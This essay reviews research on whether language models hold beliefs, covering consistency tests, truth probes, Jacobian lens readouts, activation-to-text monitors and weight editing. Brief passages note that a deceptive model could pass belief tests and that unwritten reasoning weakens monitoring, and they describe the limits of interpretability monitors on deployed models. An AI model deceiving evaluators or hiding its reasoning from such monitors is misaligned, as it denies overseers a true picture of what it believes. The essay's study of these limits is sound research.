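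Smolin and Wilder also tried giving each case two hidden numbers, and replacing the formula with a more flexible curve that still had to rise with *z*. Neither change noticeably improved the predictions. A second number would have helped if, for instance, a model's bets had depended on one estimate of the patient's risk and its screening decisions on another. But all sixteen prompts concern one yes-or-no question about each case, so we can't conclude from this result that a single number would still be enough for a wider range of tasks.

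In a harder test, the researchers fitted the formula on two of the three framings and predicted decisions in the third. They could do this because the instructions imply a threshold, τ, which they added to the formula:

logit Pr(*a* = 1 | *z*) = α + β[logit(*z*) − logit(τ)]

All the framings now have the same α and β. If α = 0, the model's threshold is the one in the instructions. With τ = 1/3, β = 2 and *z* = 0.6, the chance of acting is again 90 per cent, so the first decision in the example above is what we would expect from a model that correctly followed a 33.3 per cent instruction.

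For the most capable models, predictions about the new framing were still very accurate, with the measure corresponding to concordance close to 1 and R² roughly 0.6 to 0.8. The same was true for decisions in a domain not used for fitting, even when the framing was also new. Accurate predictions of new responses are better evidence for a belief than a good fit to responses already collected, just as a claim about fragments is more useful when it predicts new answers.

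For the best models, the stated probability alone gave over 90 per cent of the predictive performance above chance that the researchers got from all the other responses together. It was a much poorer guide for weak models. An evaluator may therefore be able to ask a capable model directly how likely it thinks something is, instead of using sixteen prompts, at least when the model has no reason to mislead.

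### Framing effects

A model that gives an event a 60 per cent probability and then refuses a bet on it that pays two to one seems to contradict itself. Smolin and Wilder estimated the degree of belief at which each model actually acted in each framing and compared it with the threshold in the instructions. In weaker models the two often differed, and the difference depended on the framing. For example, these models often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to take the equivalent action in another framing. In GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model they examined this way, these effects were largely absent.

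Smolin and Wilder don't call these effects irrational, since a cautious agent might reasonably want better odds before betting. In the worked example, the model has the same belief in both framings but applies a different rule to it in each. When *z* = 0.6, a model with a threshold of 1/2 for bets would turn down the two-to-one bet about 31 per cent of the time, but would turn down the equivalent threshold decision only 10 per cent of the time.

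We can tell a change of rule from a change of belief by looking at many cases. Raising the threshold for bets makes the model accept fewer of them, but the model should still accept bets most readily for the patients it considers most likely to be ill. If the betting prompts also changed which patients it treated as most likely to be ill, a higher threshold couldn't explain that, and the evaluator would have reason to think the framing had changed the belief itself.

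### Branching from the same reasoning

The sixteen prompts told the models to reason before answering, so each response followed different reasoning. Since models generate text partly at random, the reasoning in one run may include something from a Werewolf transcript that the reasoning in another misses. Smolin and Wilder wanted to know whether a belief formed in one run belongs to the model in general or only to that instance.

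They tested two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, on 30 cases from each domain. For each case, they had each model write five separate pieces of reasoning without committing to a number. They then returned to the end of each piece and asked for a probability five times, which produced 750 answers per model in each domain.

The piece of reasoning that preceded an answer typically explained around half the variation in the answers to a case. For example, answers might be scattered around 0.7 after one piece and around 0.4 after another. If the reasoning explained none of the variation, answers that followed the same piece would be no more alike than answers that followed different ones, and if it explained all of it, all five answers after a given piece would be identical.

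For each case, the researchers then took twenty pieces of reasoning and collected all sixteen responses after each one. They could usually predict a response fairly well from other responses that followed a different piece of reasoning about the same case. Using responses that followed the same piece generally improved the predictions, sometimes by a lot. So instances of one model tend to have similar beliefs about a case, but each can also form its own as it reasons.

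An evaluator who asks a model for a probability in one conversation and a decision in another may find a mismatch even if each instance acts on what it believes, because the two instances may have reached different conclusions.

### When models bet against what they say

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, found much less coherence. They asked seven models how likely various future events were, then gave them market prices and asked them to bet in line with their beliefs. At most 79 per cent of any model's bets were on the side its stated confidence favoured, and the GPT models bet against their stated confidence more often than not.

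Trouble with the arithmetic doesn't explain this. The researchers first offered the models bets on a fair coin, priced as if the chance of heads were 25 or 75 per cent. GPT-4o and two Gemini models bet perfectly, and most of the others at least chose the right side.

The models saw the market price only when they placed the bet, so it could have changed their estimates. A model that had put the probability at 60 per cent might lower its estimate after seeing a market price of 30 per cent. If its new estimate was 45 per cent, it should still bet that the event would happen. It would have no reason to bet if its estimate fell to 30. The price can therefore explain smaller bets more easily than bets on the opposite side.

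Misplaced thresholds could explain some of the reversals. For example, if the market price is one third and a model believes the event has a 40 per cent chance, it should back the event, but it will bet against it if it backs only events it considers more likely than not. This can happen only when the model's belief falls between the price and its threshold, so it would explain most of the GPT models' bets only if their beliefs fell in that gap on most of the questions.

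The bets themselves were quite consistent. Pal and colleagues asked for each bet under two different goals, and the direction of a model's bets correlated at around 90 per cent between the two. We would expect this if one state guided the bets and another produced the stated confidence, but also if the models responded to market prices in a fixed way, without using any belief about the event.

The models did somewhat better in two other experiments. In one, they could use a search tool, and they tended to use it more when their confidence in an answer was low, though the relationship was only moderate and in a few cases absent. In the other, they tended to give up an answer more readily under challenge if they had been less confident in it. Well-calibrated models, whose confidence matches how often they are right, weren't reliably more consistent in what they did.

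Pal and colleagues tested models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are now well behind the best. Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that the gap between what models say and what they do shrinks as models become more capable. The methods also differ. Pal and colleagues treat each stated confidence as the belief and compare each bet with it. Smolin and Wilder treat every response as a noisy sign of the belief and let each decision have its own threshold, so they can find a single belief behind responses that don't match exactly.

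In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), models gave useful estimates of their own confidence but kept answering questions when the penalty for a mistake was so high that they should have declined. A threshold can account for this kind of failure. In the formula, α was too high for answering. Such a model may have a good belief about whether it is right but a poor policy for acting on it. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) compared the beliefs that models stated while choosing experiments with the beliefs that their choices implied. The two agreed well, although the models changed both too much in response to new data.

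### Knowing more than they say

A model's stated probability can be broadly accurate and still omit information that the model uses elsewhere. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, tested for this by asking models for a patient's probability of disease in one conversation and for a diagnosis in another. Suppose a model gives each patient in a large group a 30 per cent probability of disease but diagnoses it in only some of them. If 45 per cent of the diagnosed patients have the disease, compared with 20 per cent of the others, the diagnoses contain information that the stated probability left out.

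If a model's stated probability contained everything the model used, adding its diagnosis would not improve predictions of who is ill. Yamin and colleagues tested four models on four medical datasets, and the diagnosis improved the predictions in all sixteen combinations. The improvement was small for the stronger models. With GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting, adding the diagnosis reduced the prediction error by about 5 per cent on average, compared with about 15 per cent for the much weaker Llama 4 Scout.

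They also tested whether models became steadily more likely to diagnose the disease as their stated probability rose. The results clearly fitted this pattern in nine of the sixteen combinations, were compatible with it in six, and clearly violated it in one, which was Llama on a dataset about children with fever.

These failures show that the stated probability doesn't fully account for a model's decisions, but the model might still have a single belief. Suppose it has one degree of belief but reports it imprecisely, saying 30 per cent when the underlying value is sometimes 25 and sometimes 35. Its diagnoses depend on the underlying value, so they will carry information that the report lacks. When Smolin and Wilder ran a similar check on *z*, which they estimated from all sixteen responses, they found little information left over for highly capable models.

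### Probabilities that don't add up

A model's beliefs can guide its actions and still break the rules of probability. Yamin and colleagues tested one of these rules by asking models about a patient with and without an extra piece of information. Suppose a model estimates that a patient has a 20 per cent chance of heart disease. It also estimates that the chance would be 40 per cent if the patient smoked and 10 per cent if not, and that there is a 50 per cent chance that the patient smokes. Its first estimate should then have been 25 per cent, the average of 40 and 10. The models typically made much larger errors of this kind than a standard statistical method did. Models that did well on the tests of decisions didn't necessarily do well on this one.

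The errors depend partly on whether a model can see its earlier answers. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) tested three rules:

- The probabilities of all the alternatives must add up to 1.
- A broader claim must be at least as probable as a narrower one that it includes.
- The same event must get the same probability however one describes it.

Models' answers often broke these rules when the researchers asked the questions in separate conversations, but stronger models' answers mostly followed them within one conversation. This may be because each conversation leads to a different belief. Alternatively, a model may calculate later answers from earlier ones, giving 30 per cent for no rain because the conversation already contains its answer of 70 per cent for rain. In that case, the coherence comes from the text of the conversation and needn't reflect a belief the model had before the conversation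 began.

Researchers have also studied how beliefs change with evidence. Bayes' theorem gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should raise or lower a probability. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) measured how closely models' changes follow the theorem and found that larger and more capable models follow it more closely. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) applied the same measure during games and found that models followed the theorem less closely as the games went on. In *Elicitation Matters* (2026), models could end up with different results when they received the same observations in a different order, whereas the standard statistical method used for comparison always reached the same final state.

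Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, compared several ways for a model to update on evidence. They measured how far each one departs from Bayes' theorem, which they call the information processing gap. Some produced nearly perfect updates, and others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb, which often led to better results on the tasks. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilities describe the world badly, so reasoning from them correctly doesn't help. A model may therefore do well because it departs from its stated probabilities, which makes it harder to say that those probabilities are its beliefs.

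In *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's belief stays the same as a conversation gets longer. They used multiple-choice questions in which every option is correct, so a model couldn't appear consistent just by being good at the task. Size alone didn't make models more consistent. Further training on code and mathematics did, but those models also made more logical mistakes. A model can therefore keep the same belief more reliably while reasoning from it less well, so measuring only one of these could mislead an evaluator about the other.

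These findings are evidence against the idea that models store precise probabilities and report them when asked. They are weaker evidence against a single belief, because people also give inconsistent probabilities. Yamin and colleagues accept that someone could sincerely hold beliefs that break the rules of probability and still act on them systematically. Smolin and Wilder likewise suggest that even weaker models can have degrees of belief without holding them as exact probabilities.

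### One state or several that agree

Yamin and colleagues test whether a model's decisions add no information to its stated probability and whether they change with that probability in the right direction. They prove that if a model passes both tests, its behaviour on the cases tested exactly matches that of some roughly rational agent that truly holds the stated belief. They describe this as closer to failing to refute the belief than to proving it, since a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could also pass both tests.

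An honest model could also pass with no single belief state inside it. Suppose it had sixteen separate mechanisms, one for each of Smolin and Wilder's prompts. All sixteen prompts about a patient contain the same profile, with details such as age, blood pressure and diabetes. If each mechanism had learned to weigh these details in much the same way, the sixteen responses would rise and fall together from patient to patient, and one number per patient would predict them all. An interpretationist could still credit the model with one belief, but a representationalist would want to know what the model had stored.

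Good predictions in new framings don't rule out separate mechanisms, since each could have learned to follow instructions about thresholds. The branching test goes a little further. Responses that followed the same reasoning were more alike than other responses about the same patient, so the profile can't be all that links them. But the shared reasoning was text in the context, and sixteen mechanisms could each have processed it separately.

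The problem is worse in one respect for capable models. The better each of the sixteen mechanisms is at its own task, the more closely its responses will match the facts about the patient, and the more closely all sixteen will agree. We should therefore expect high concordance whether the model has one accurate state or sixteen.

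## Reading beliefs from activations

An evaluator has to look inside a model to find out whether it has one accurate state or sixteen. Researchers can record every number that a language model computes, and Herrmann and Levinstein recommend starting there because the usual ways of finding out what people believe don't transfer well to models. For example, we can learn which of two claims a person thinks is more likely by letting them choose between a dollar if the first is true and a dollar if the second is true. A model can't receive the dollar, and we don't know whether it would want one. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose looking for an internal representation of truth, meaning some way in which the model marks sentences as true or false and then uses those marks to produce its output.

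### How a truth probe works

Researchers usually look for this mark with a truth probe, a probe trained to tell true sentences from false ones. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, follow a typical procedure. They feed the model sentences known to be true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France", one at a time, and record the activations of one layer at each sentence's final full stop. Attention only carries information forward, so only the end of the sentence can draw on all of it. In Llama 3.1 8B, the model they studied most closely, this gives 4,096 numbers per sentence.

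They keep 30 per cent of the sentences for testing and train the probe on the rest. The formula is:

Pr(true) = σ(*w* · (*h* − μ)), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>)

Here *h* is the list of activations for a sentence, μ is the average of these lists over the training sentences, and *w* is a list of weights. The probe subtracts μ from *h*, multiplies each resulting number by its weight and adds up the products. The function σ turns the total into a probability that the sentence is true. Training adjusts *w* until true sentences get high probabilities and false ones get low probabilities, but doesn't change the language model. We can also think of *w* as a direction in the space of possible activations, which researchers call a *truth direction*.

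Suppose a layer had only two activations, with μ = (1, 2) and *w* = (1.5, −1). If "Cakes bake at 350°F" produces the activations (3, 3), subtracting the average leaves (2, 1). The total is 1.5 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 2, and σ(2) is about 0.88. If "Cakes bake at 450°F" produces (0, 3), the total is −2.5 and the probability is about 0.08.

To apply the probe to a new sentence, researchers take the sentence's activations from the same layer and position and reuse *w* and μ. They often score probes by *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen true sentence gets a higher value than a randomly chosen false one. A perfect probe scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. A score of 0 means the probe ranks every false sentence above every true one.

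A probe with thousands of weights might succeed because of its own training, even if the model has learned nothing about truth. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by replacing the weights of Llama 3.1 8B with random ones. Four kinds of probe then scored between 0.50 and 0.58 on new sentences about animals, compared with 1 for all four when the model had its trained weights.

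### Four standards

A probe can sort sentences correctly by detecting something other than what the model takes to be true. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for deciding whether a representation is enough like a belief:

- *Accuracy*: on questions where the model should know the answer, the readings are mostly right.
- *Coherence*: the readings fit together as beliefs should. A claim and its negation get opposite readings, paraphrases get the same one, and the method also works on combinations of sentences.
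- *Uniformity*: the same method of reading works across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers.
- *Use*: the model relies on the representation, as one relies on a belief, when it decides what to output.

A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree. The better it meets them overall, the more useful it is to treat it as a belief.

The argument for requiring accuracy is that we attribute beliefs to a model partly to explain why it performs so well, and true beliefs explain success. The requirement also resembles a philosophical principle for interpreting speakers of an unknown language, which is to assume at first that they are right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that beliefs be reasonable, since someone could train a model entirely on falsehoods. But it is hard to say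 which falsehoods a model could reasonably believe after training on most of the good text on the internet.

Researchers can test accuracy only on sentences whose truth nobody disputes, and those sentences tend to share other properties. For example, they may be easy to check online, or most people in Western countries may believe them. A probe could score well by detecting either property instead of truth.

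In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on true and false sentences about five subjects, such as animals and chemical elements, and tested them on a sixth. The probes did well, but the sentences contained no negations. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the probes for another model, LLaMA 30B, and added sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, where guessing would score about 50, even after they trained the probes on some other negated sentences. This showed that the probes had not detected the model's beliefs.

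Herrmann and Levinstein give several reasons for coherence. Theories of rational belief require it, and a measurement should give the same result when we take it in slightly different ways. Coherence also lets us treat the model as having roughly one view of the world. In practice, we can also test for it without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but a coherent model shouldn't believe both that it does and that it doesn't.

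In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues used this idea to train probes without labels. Their method takes a sentence and its negation, and the probe gives them probabilities *p*⁺ and *p*⁻. Training minimises this quantity:

(1 − *p*⁺ − *p*⁻)² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The part before the plus sign is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The part after it keeps the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. Lower scores are better, and a probe that answers 0.6 and 0.4 scores 0.16, while one that answers 0.99 and 0.01 scores 0.0001. Training therefore pushes the answers towards 0 and 1 however sure the model is, so the answers can't be read as the model's degrees of belief.

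Burns and colleagues often reached accuracies above 80 per cent with this method. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried it on simple sentences and their negations, the probes minimised the loss almost perfectly but were right only 50 to 57 per cent of the time. The loss is low for any property that a sentence has exactly when its negation lacks it. Truth is one such property, but so is being true in the world of a particular novel. A probe's readings could therefore be perfectly coherent and yet describe the novel instead of what the model believes.

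Uniformity matters in practice because we most want to read a model's beliefs on topics where we don't know the answers, and we can't train a probe on those. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that a model could represent truth differently for each topic. Such a model would have beliefs in some sense, but no single representation of truth. Uniformity isn't enough to identify beliefs, though, because a model may also represent grammatical number in the same way whatever a sentence is about.

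A representation has to be used to count as a belief, because beliefs guide what we do. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's examples, a model has to choose between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple for a walk in the rain. If researchers push its activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and it chooses the newspaper, it was probably relying on that representation. But models also rely on representations of grammatical number, which aren't beliefs, so use isn't enough either. The right use of a belief is also hard to define, because an honest model and a deceptive one both do better with true beliefs but will say opposite things.

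### Which models and which layers

Bao and colleagues doubted that the probes caused the trouble with negation. They trained four kinds of probe on plain statements about six subjects and tested them on the negated versions. All the probes failed on every subject with Llama 2 7B, a weak model, and succeeded on every subject with Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, the strongest they tried. With models in between, the probes succeeded on four or five subjects. The kind of probe made little difference among the better models. Bao and colleagues concluded that some models don't represent truth consistently. However, they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, so a probe only had to do slightly better than chance.

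Poulis and colleagues found that the result also depends on the layer. They trained a probe at each of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on new statements of the same kind. On negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes from layers 4 to 10 almost always scored false statements higher than true ones, giving an AUROC close to 0, where chance would give 0.5.

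A probe that detected something "not" doesn't affect, such as whether Paris goes with the country named, would be right about plain statements and wrong about negated ones. In the middle layers, the probes handled both. Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the variation related to truth lay along a direction that reverses with "not", and how much lay along one that doesn't. At layer 7, about 38 per cent lay along the direction that reverses and about 10 per cent along the other. At layer 12 each share was about a third, and in later layers the direction that doesn't reverse had the larger share.

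Bao and colleagues used one layer per model. For this model they used layer 13, close to the point where the two directions were equally strong, and a later layer might have given better results. But the choice of layer probably doesn't explain Levinstein and Herrmann's failure, since they mostly used late layers. Bao and colleagues' explanation fits better, because Levinstein and Herrmann used an early model.

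These probes also work to some extent outside the sentences used to train them. Bao and colleagues trained a probe on plain and negated statements and applied it to Llama 3.1 8B's answers to trivia questions. The probe marked 80 per cent of the answers as true, and 64 per cent of those were right, compared with 55 per cent of all the answers.

The probes do much worse when judging a statement requires computation. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on these statements, while one trained on lists of five reached 0.82. The activations therefore carried information about which statements were true, but not along the direction the first probe had learned.

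Putting the question "Is the following correct?" before a statement about a city made the truth direction almost perpendicular to the one found without the question. This alone doesn't show that the model represents truth in two different ways. If true sentences produce the activations (1, 1) and false ones produce (−1, −1), a probe that uses only the first number and a probe that uses only the second will both be perfect, although their directions are perpendicular. Better evidence is that probes trained without the question sometimes did much worse when it was present. Rewording the question made little difference. Other researchers have found that truth directions can flip during a conversation.

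### The standards applied

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied all four standards. They probed both the main stream of activations, which every layer reads from and adds to, and individual *attention heads*, the units within a layer that carry information between words. Large models did well on accuracy, and changing the activations along the probe's direction reliably changed their behavior. Training probes on varied data produced directions that worked across subjects. Coherence was only moderate. The results were especially encouraging for the heads. Mendozza and Søgaard think the findings support crediting models with beliefs on some standard philosophical accounts, including a minimal form of functionalism.

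Coherence is the standard that matters most for deciding whether paraphrases express one belief, and the models did least well on it. I would also be careful with the result on uniformity, because a probe could make two separate representations of truth look like one. Suppose a model represents truth about cities with its first activation and truth about animals with its second. A probe trained on both subjects could give each activation a weight of 1 and classify statements about both correctly.

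Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested how easily a probe's verdict of "true" changes. They used sixteen open models and three subject areas. The statements were true, false, about well-known fictional things such as Bikini Bottom, or about things with invented names that no model could have seen, such as a city called Norminsk. They first trained a probe to separate the true statements from all the others. They then relabelled the statements with invented names as true, retrained the probe and counted how many of the original true statements it no longer classified as true. They did the same with the fictional statements.

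They also ran a version with prompts. They asked each model whether a true statement was true, false or neither, and then asked again with a hundred invented or fictional statements placed before the question. The table gives the percentage of true statements that went from accepted to not accepted:

| Subject | Probe, invented words | Probe, fiction | Prompt, invented words | Prompt, fiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
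| Locations of cities | 2.1 | 0.4 | 36.3 | 26.1 |
| Uses of medicines | 4.5 | 0.6 | 27.1 | 24.6 |
| Definitions of words | 32.7 | 4.1 | 21.4 | 18.4 |

In the probe experiment, only the labels changed and the models' activations stayed exactly the same, so what Dies and colleagues describe as retractions of beliefs were changes in the probe. The 32.7 per cent figure shows that true definitions lie close to definitions of invented words, so a probe trained to accept the invented ones has a different boundary. The beliefs an evaluator reads from such a probe therefore depend partly on the choice of labels.

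In the prompt experiment, the models did process something new. They had initially accepted only about 61 per cent of the true statements about cities, so the drop of 36.3 percentage points means they gave up nearly six in ten of those. The length of the list may explain some of this, since Dies and colleagues didn't test a list of a hundred ordinary true statements for comparison. But on every subject, the invented words had a larger effect than the fiction.

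### A mark that all true sentences share

Even a truth probe that met all four standards would not show that two paraphrases share a state specific to them.

In the example with two activations, "Cakes bake at 350°F" produced (3, 3), and the probe gave it 0.88. Suppose a paraphrase about how hot the oven should be produces (1, 0), and "Paris is in France" produces (5, 6). Their totals are 1.5 × 0 + 2 = 2 and 1.5 × 4 − 4 = 2, so the probe gives all three sentences 0.88. The score therefore doesn't distinguish the paraphrase from the sentence about Paris. Distance doesn't distinguish them either, because their activations are equally far from those for the original.

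The probe reduces thousands of activations to one number, which doesn't identify the claim the model is processing. If two paraphrases both score as true, that doesn't show that the model draws on the same stored entry for both. The model could store a separate entry for each wording of each fact and still mark all the true ones along a single direction.

A representationalist could say that the truth direction is a candidate for the belief box. The direction might show that the model treats some content as true, but it doesn't show which content, or whether two wordings use the same stored item.

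### Looking for the content

To find a state specific to the belief about cakes, researchers would have to compare paraphrases with other true sentences. The experiment could go as follows:

1. Choose many facts from one narrow subject, such as the baking temperatures of cakes, pizzas and bread. With a wider mix, a method could succeed just by detecting that a sentence was about baking.
2. Write several paraphrases of each fact, in more than one language.
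3. Add sentences that share nearly all their words with one of the originals but differ in content. "The dog is to the right of the cup" has almost the same words as "The cup is to the right of the dog", while the true paraphrase, "The dog is to the left of the cup", has to use a different one.
4. Record the activations at every layer and subtract the part along the truth direction, so that sentences don't count as alike merely because they are all true.
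5. Train a classifier to identify the fact from some of the wordings, and test it on wordings and languages that it hasn't met.

If a classifier trained on a model's activations still works on new paraphrases, and a classifier that sees only the words does not, the activations for those paraphrases share something specific to their content. Running the same test on a model with random weights would show whether this shared feature comes from the model's training.

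Finding the same internal state across paraphrases and contexts would not be enough to identify it as a belief. A model that understands English should process two paraphrases of "Cakes bake at 450°F" in similar ways, whether or not it believes them. The shared pattern would show what the model is considering, but we would need other evidence that the model takes it to be true.

*Belief–Reality Separation Lives in Routing over a Shared Value Slot* gives evidence that models can separate what someone believes from what is true. In a typical case, a model reads that Anna believes a cup is blue, although it is red. The model answers blue when asked about Anna's belief and red when asked about the cup. The researchers found that one part of the activations carries the colour and another selects whose view the answer should follow. When they put the part that carries the colour from one kind of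 question into the other, the answer moved 87 to 95 per cent of the way to the new colour in three models, compared with about 3 per cent expected if there were no real effect.

So the state that carries "blue" is much the same whether blue is the real colour or only what Anna thinks, and it doesn't show whether the model accepts that content. A truth direction may show acceptance, but it has no particular content. To identify a single belief about cakes, researchers would need to find both the state and the direction, and show that the model connects them.

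Some of the best evidence for content that stays the same when the wording changes comes from translated prompts. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "The opposite of 'small' is" in English, French and Chinese. They broke its activations down into *features*, directions that tend to be active when the model processes one recognisable thing. Many of the same features, including ones for smallness and for opposites, were active in all three languages, while language-specific features helped determine the language of the answer. When the researchers replaced the features for "small" with ones for "hot", the model answered with the word for "cold" in each language.

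This is hard to explain if each wording has its own entry. But smallness and oppositeness are concepts, not beliefs, so these features are more like the states for individual words in Evans's imaginary language. A model could have one feature for cakes and one for 350 that it uses in every language, without having a single item that connects them. Models also give different answers to the same factual question in different languages, so shared concepts don't guarantee shared beliefs.

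### Turning activations into words

A probe detects only what it was trained to detect. Newer tools give a less restricted description of what a model is processing. One is the *Jacobian lens*, which Anthropic's researchers introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026).

The lens starts from the fact that a small change to the activations at one layer affects everything the model computes afterwards. The researchers measured how such changes affect the final layer, both at the same word and at later ones, and averaged the results over a thousand texts. This gives one large table of numbers for each layer ℓ, written *J*<sub>ℓ</sub>. To read the activations *h* at that layer, they calculate:

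lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* · norm(*J*<sub>ℓ</sub> *h*))

Multiplying by *J*<sub>ℓ</sub> estimates what the activations would contribute to the final layer in an average text. Averaging over many texts removes what is peculiar to any one of them. The model's own last step is then applied, in which "norm" rescales the numbers, *W* turns them into a score for each word or piece of a word, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranking of words that the activations incline the model to produce sooner or later.

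In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 copied a sentence about a crooked painting while following an instruction to work out 3² − 2 silently. At one point in the copied text, the lens showed "arithmetic" in earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven". The model wrote none of these words.

The researchers also used the lens to change activations. When they asked the model to think of a sport, it chose soccer. They then swapped the part of its activations that the lens associates with soccer for the part it associates with rugby, and the model reported that it had been thinking of rugby. Over many such trials, the new item was among the model's top five answers 88 per cent of the time.

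The researchers then divided the model's representation of each concept into the part that the lens can express and the rest. The first part made up only 6 or 7 per cent of the variation, but swapping it alone worked on 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for swapping the rest. A small part of the representation therefore controls most of what the model reports about the concept.

The other part can affect what the model does. Hugging Face's *J-Space* describes an experiment in which Claude read a passage in Spanish. After a swap with the lens, Claude answered "Victor Hugo" to a question that depended on the passage's language, as if the passage were in French. But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote good Spanish. The model seems to have at least two routes for using the same fact, one for reporting and reasoning about it and one for producing text automatically.

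That is a problem for anyone who assumes that matching responses have a common cause. Before the swap, the model's answer and its Spanish would have agreed, and an evaluator could easily have attributed both to one state. The kitchen assistant might be similar, with one state behind its answers about cakes and another behind its oven code. But the language of a passage affects nearly every word a model writes, so it may affect the output through a separate route that a fact about cakes lacks.

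The lens is a limited way to read beliefs. It works with single words or pieces of words, and in roughly the first third of the layers its output is mostly noise. It also gives a list of words rather than a claim, so if it showed "Anna", "Ben" and "admires", we wouldn't know who admired whom. A word can appear without the model accepting any claim about it. When the model was told to concentrate on citrus fruits, "orange" appeared near the top of the list. When told to ignore something, the model still represented it more than it did with no instruction. If the lens showed 450 while a model answered a question about cakes, the model might believe that figure or might have recognized it as a mistake.

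In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) explain that some positions in a text contribute very noisy measurements to the average. Their improved version works mostly by discarding these, and it reveals the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, treats what the lens picks out as a useful approximation of the model's thinking.

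Other tools, such as the *activation oracles* Anthropic presented in December 2025, produce whole sentences. These are language models trained to answer questions about their own activations. An evaluator could record the activations during a request for oven code and ask the oracle what temperature they encode for cakes. But the oracle might answer 350 because of what it learned about cakes in training, whatever the activations contain. One way to check would be to use activations from a model that researchers have trained to accept 450 as the correct temperature. Researchers also test truth probes on implanted claims of this kind.

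Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduced a method that doesn't need questions. According to Glitchwire's *Anthropic's Just Read Claude's Hidden Thoughts for the First Time*, one model turns activations into text, and another tries to rebuild the activations from that text alone. Researchers train the two together, so a description that leaves out something important makes the rebuilding worse. This rewards text that is useful for rebuilding, which may not be true. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* warns that the descriptions can contain false claims and vary with the layer. Variation between layers makes beliefs harder to count, because two descriptions of the same run could look like two beliefs.

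Anthropic nevertheless relies on such tools more than it used to. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team has moved from trying to explain neural networks completely to safety work that can help within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems that way, so reading its written reasoning may reveal less. Tools that put activations into words are now the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs on deployed models, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

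The text from these tools is best treated as a hypothesis. If it suggests that the kitchen assistant believes cakes bake at 450°F, an evaluator can test this by changing the activations that produced that description and checking whether the recipes, the code and the energy estimate all change too.

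## Changing the model and seeing which answers move

Researchers can apply Evans's test for a common cause to language models by altering the weights or activations and seeing which answers change together. But answers can change together without having a common cause.

Suppose the kitchen assistant has a separate entry for each kind of question about cakes, and a developer trains it on thousands of texts in which bakers, engineers and accountants all use 450°F. The training may rewrite every entry, so the answers would change together even though they share no internal state. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how narrow the change was. If correcting one sentence about cakes also changes the oven code, that is good evidence of a shared state, and much stronger than if changing the code takes thousands of texts.

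### Editing one fact in the weights

Some of the narrowest changes come from *weight editing*, in which researchers alter a small part of a model's weights to replace one fact. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, use the example of the French actress Danielle Darrieux, whose mother tongue the researchers want to change from French to English. The usual procedure is:

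1. Find the word whose activations have the most influence on the answer. This is often the last part of the subject's name, here "Darrieux".
2. Find the layer where changing those activations works best, and choose a table of weights there, *W*.
3. Record *k*, the activations for "Darrieux" that go into *W*.
4. Search for *m*, an output from *W* that would make the model answer "English".
5. Add a change Δ to *W*, so that *k* now produces *m* and other inputs produce nearly the same outputs as before.

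The last step amounts to choosing Δ to minimise:

‖(*W* + Δ)*k* − *m*‖ + λ Σ<sub>j</sub> ‖(*W* + Δ)*k*<sub>j</sub> − *m*<sub>j</sub>‖

The part before the plus sign measures how far the edit is from its target. In the rest, each *k*<sub>j</sub> is an input from unrelated text, *m*<sub>j</sub> is its output before the edit, and λ sets how much weight to give to preserving those outputs.

With one fact and nothing to preserve, a simple solution is Δ = (*m* − *Wk*)*k*ᵀ/(*k*·*k*). Multiplying this Δ by *k* gives *m* − *Wk*, the difference between the target output and the current one. Multiplying it by an input at right angles to *k* gives zero, so the edit doesn't change the output for that input. An input that partly overlaps with *k* gets part of the change.

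Researchers commonly score edits for reliability, generality and locality. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) illustrates these criteria with an edit about the president of Mexico. The edit is reliable if the model answers "Claudia Sheinbaum" to the question used for the edit, general if the model also gives that answer when the question is reworded, and local if unrelated knowledge stays intact.

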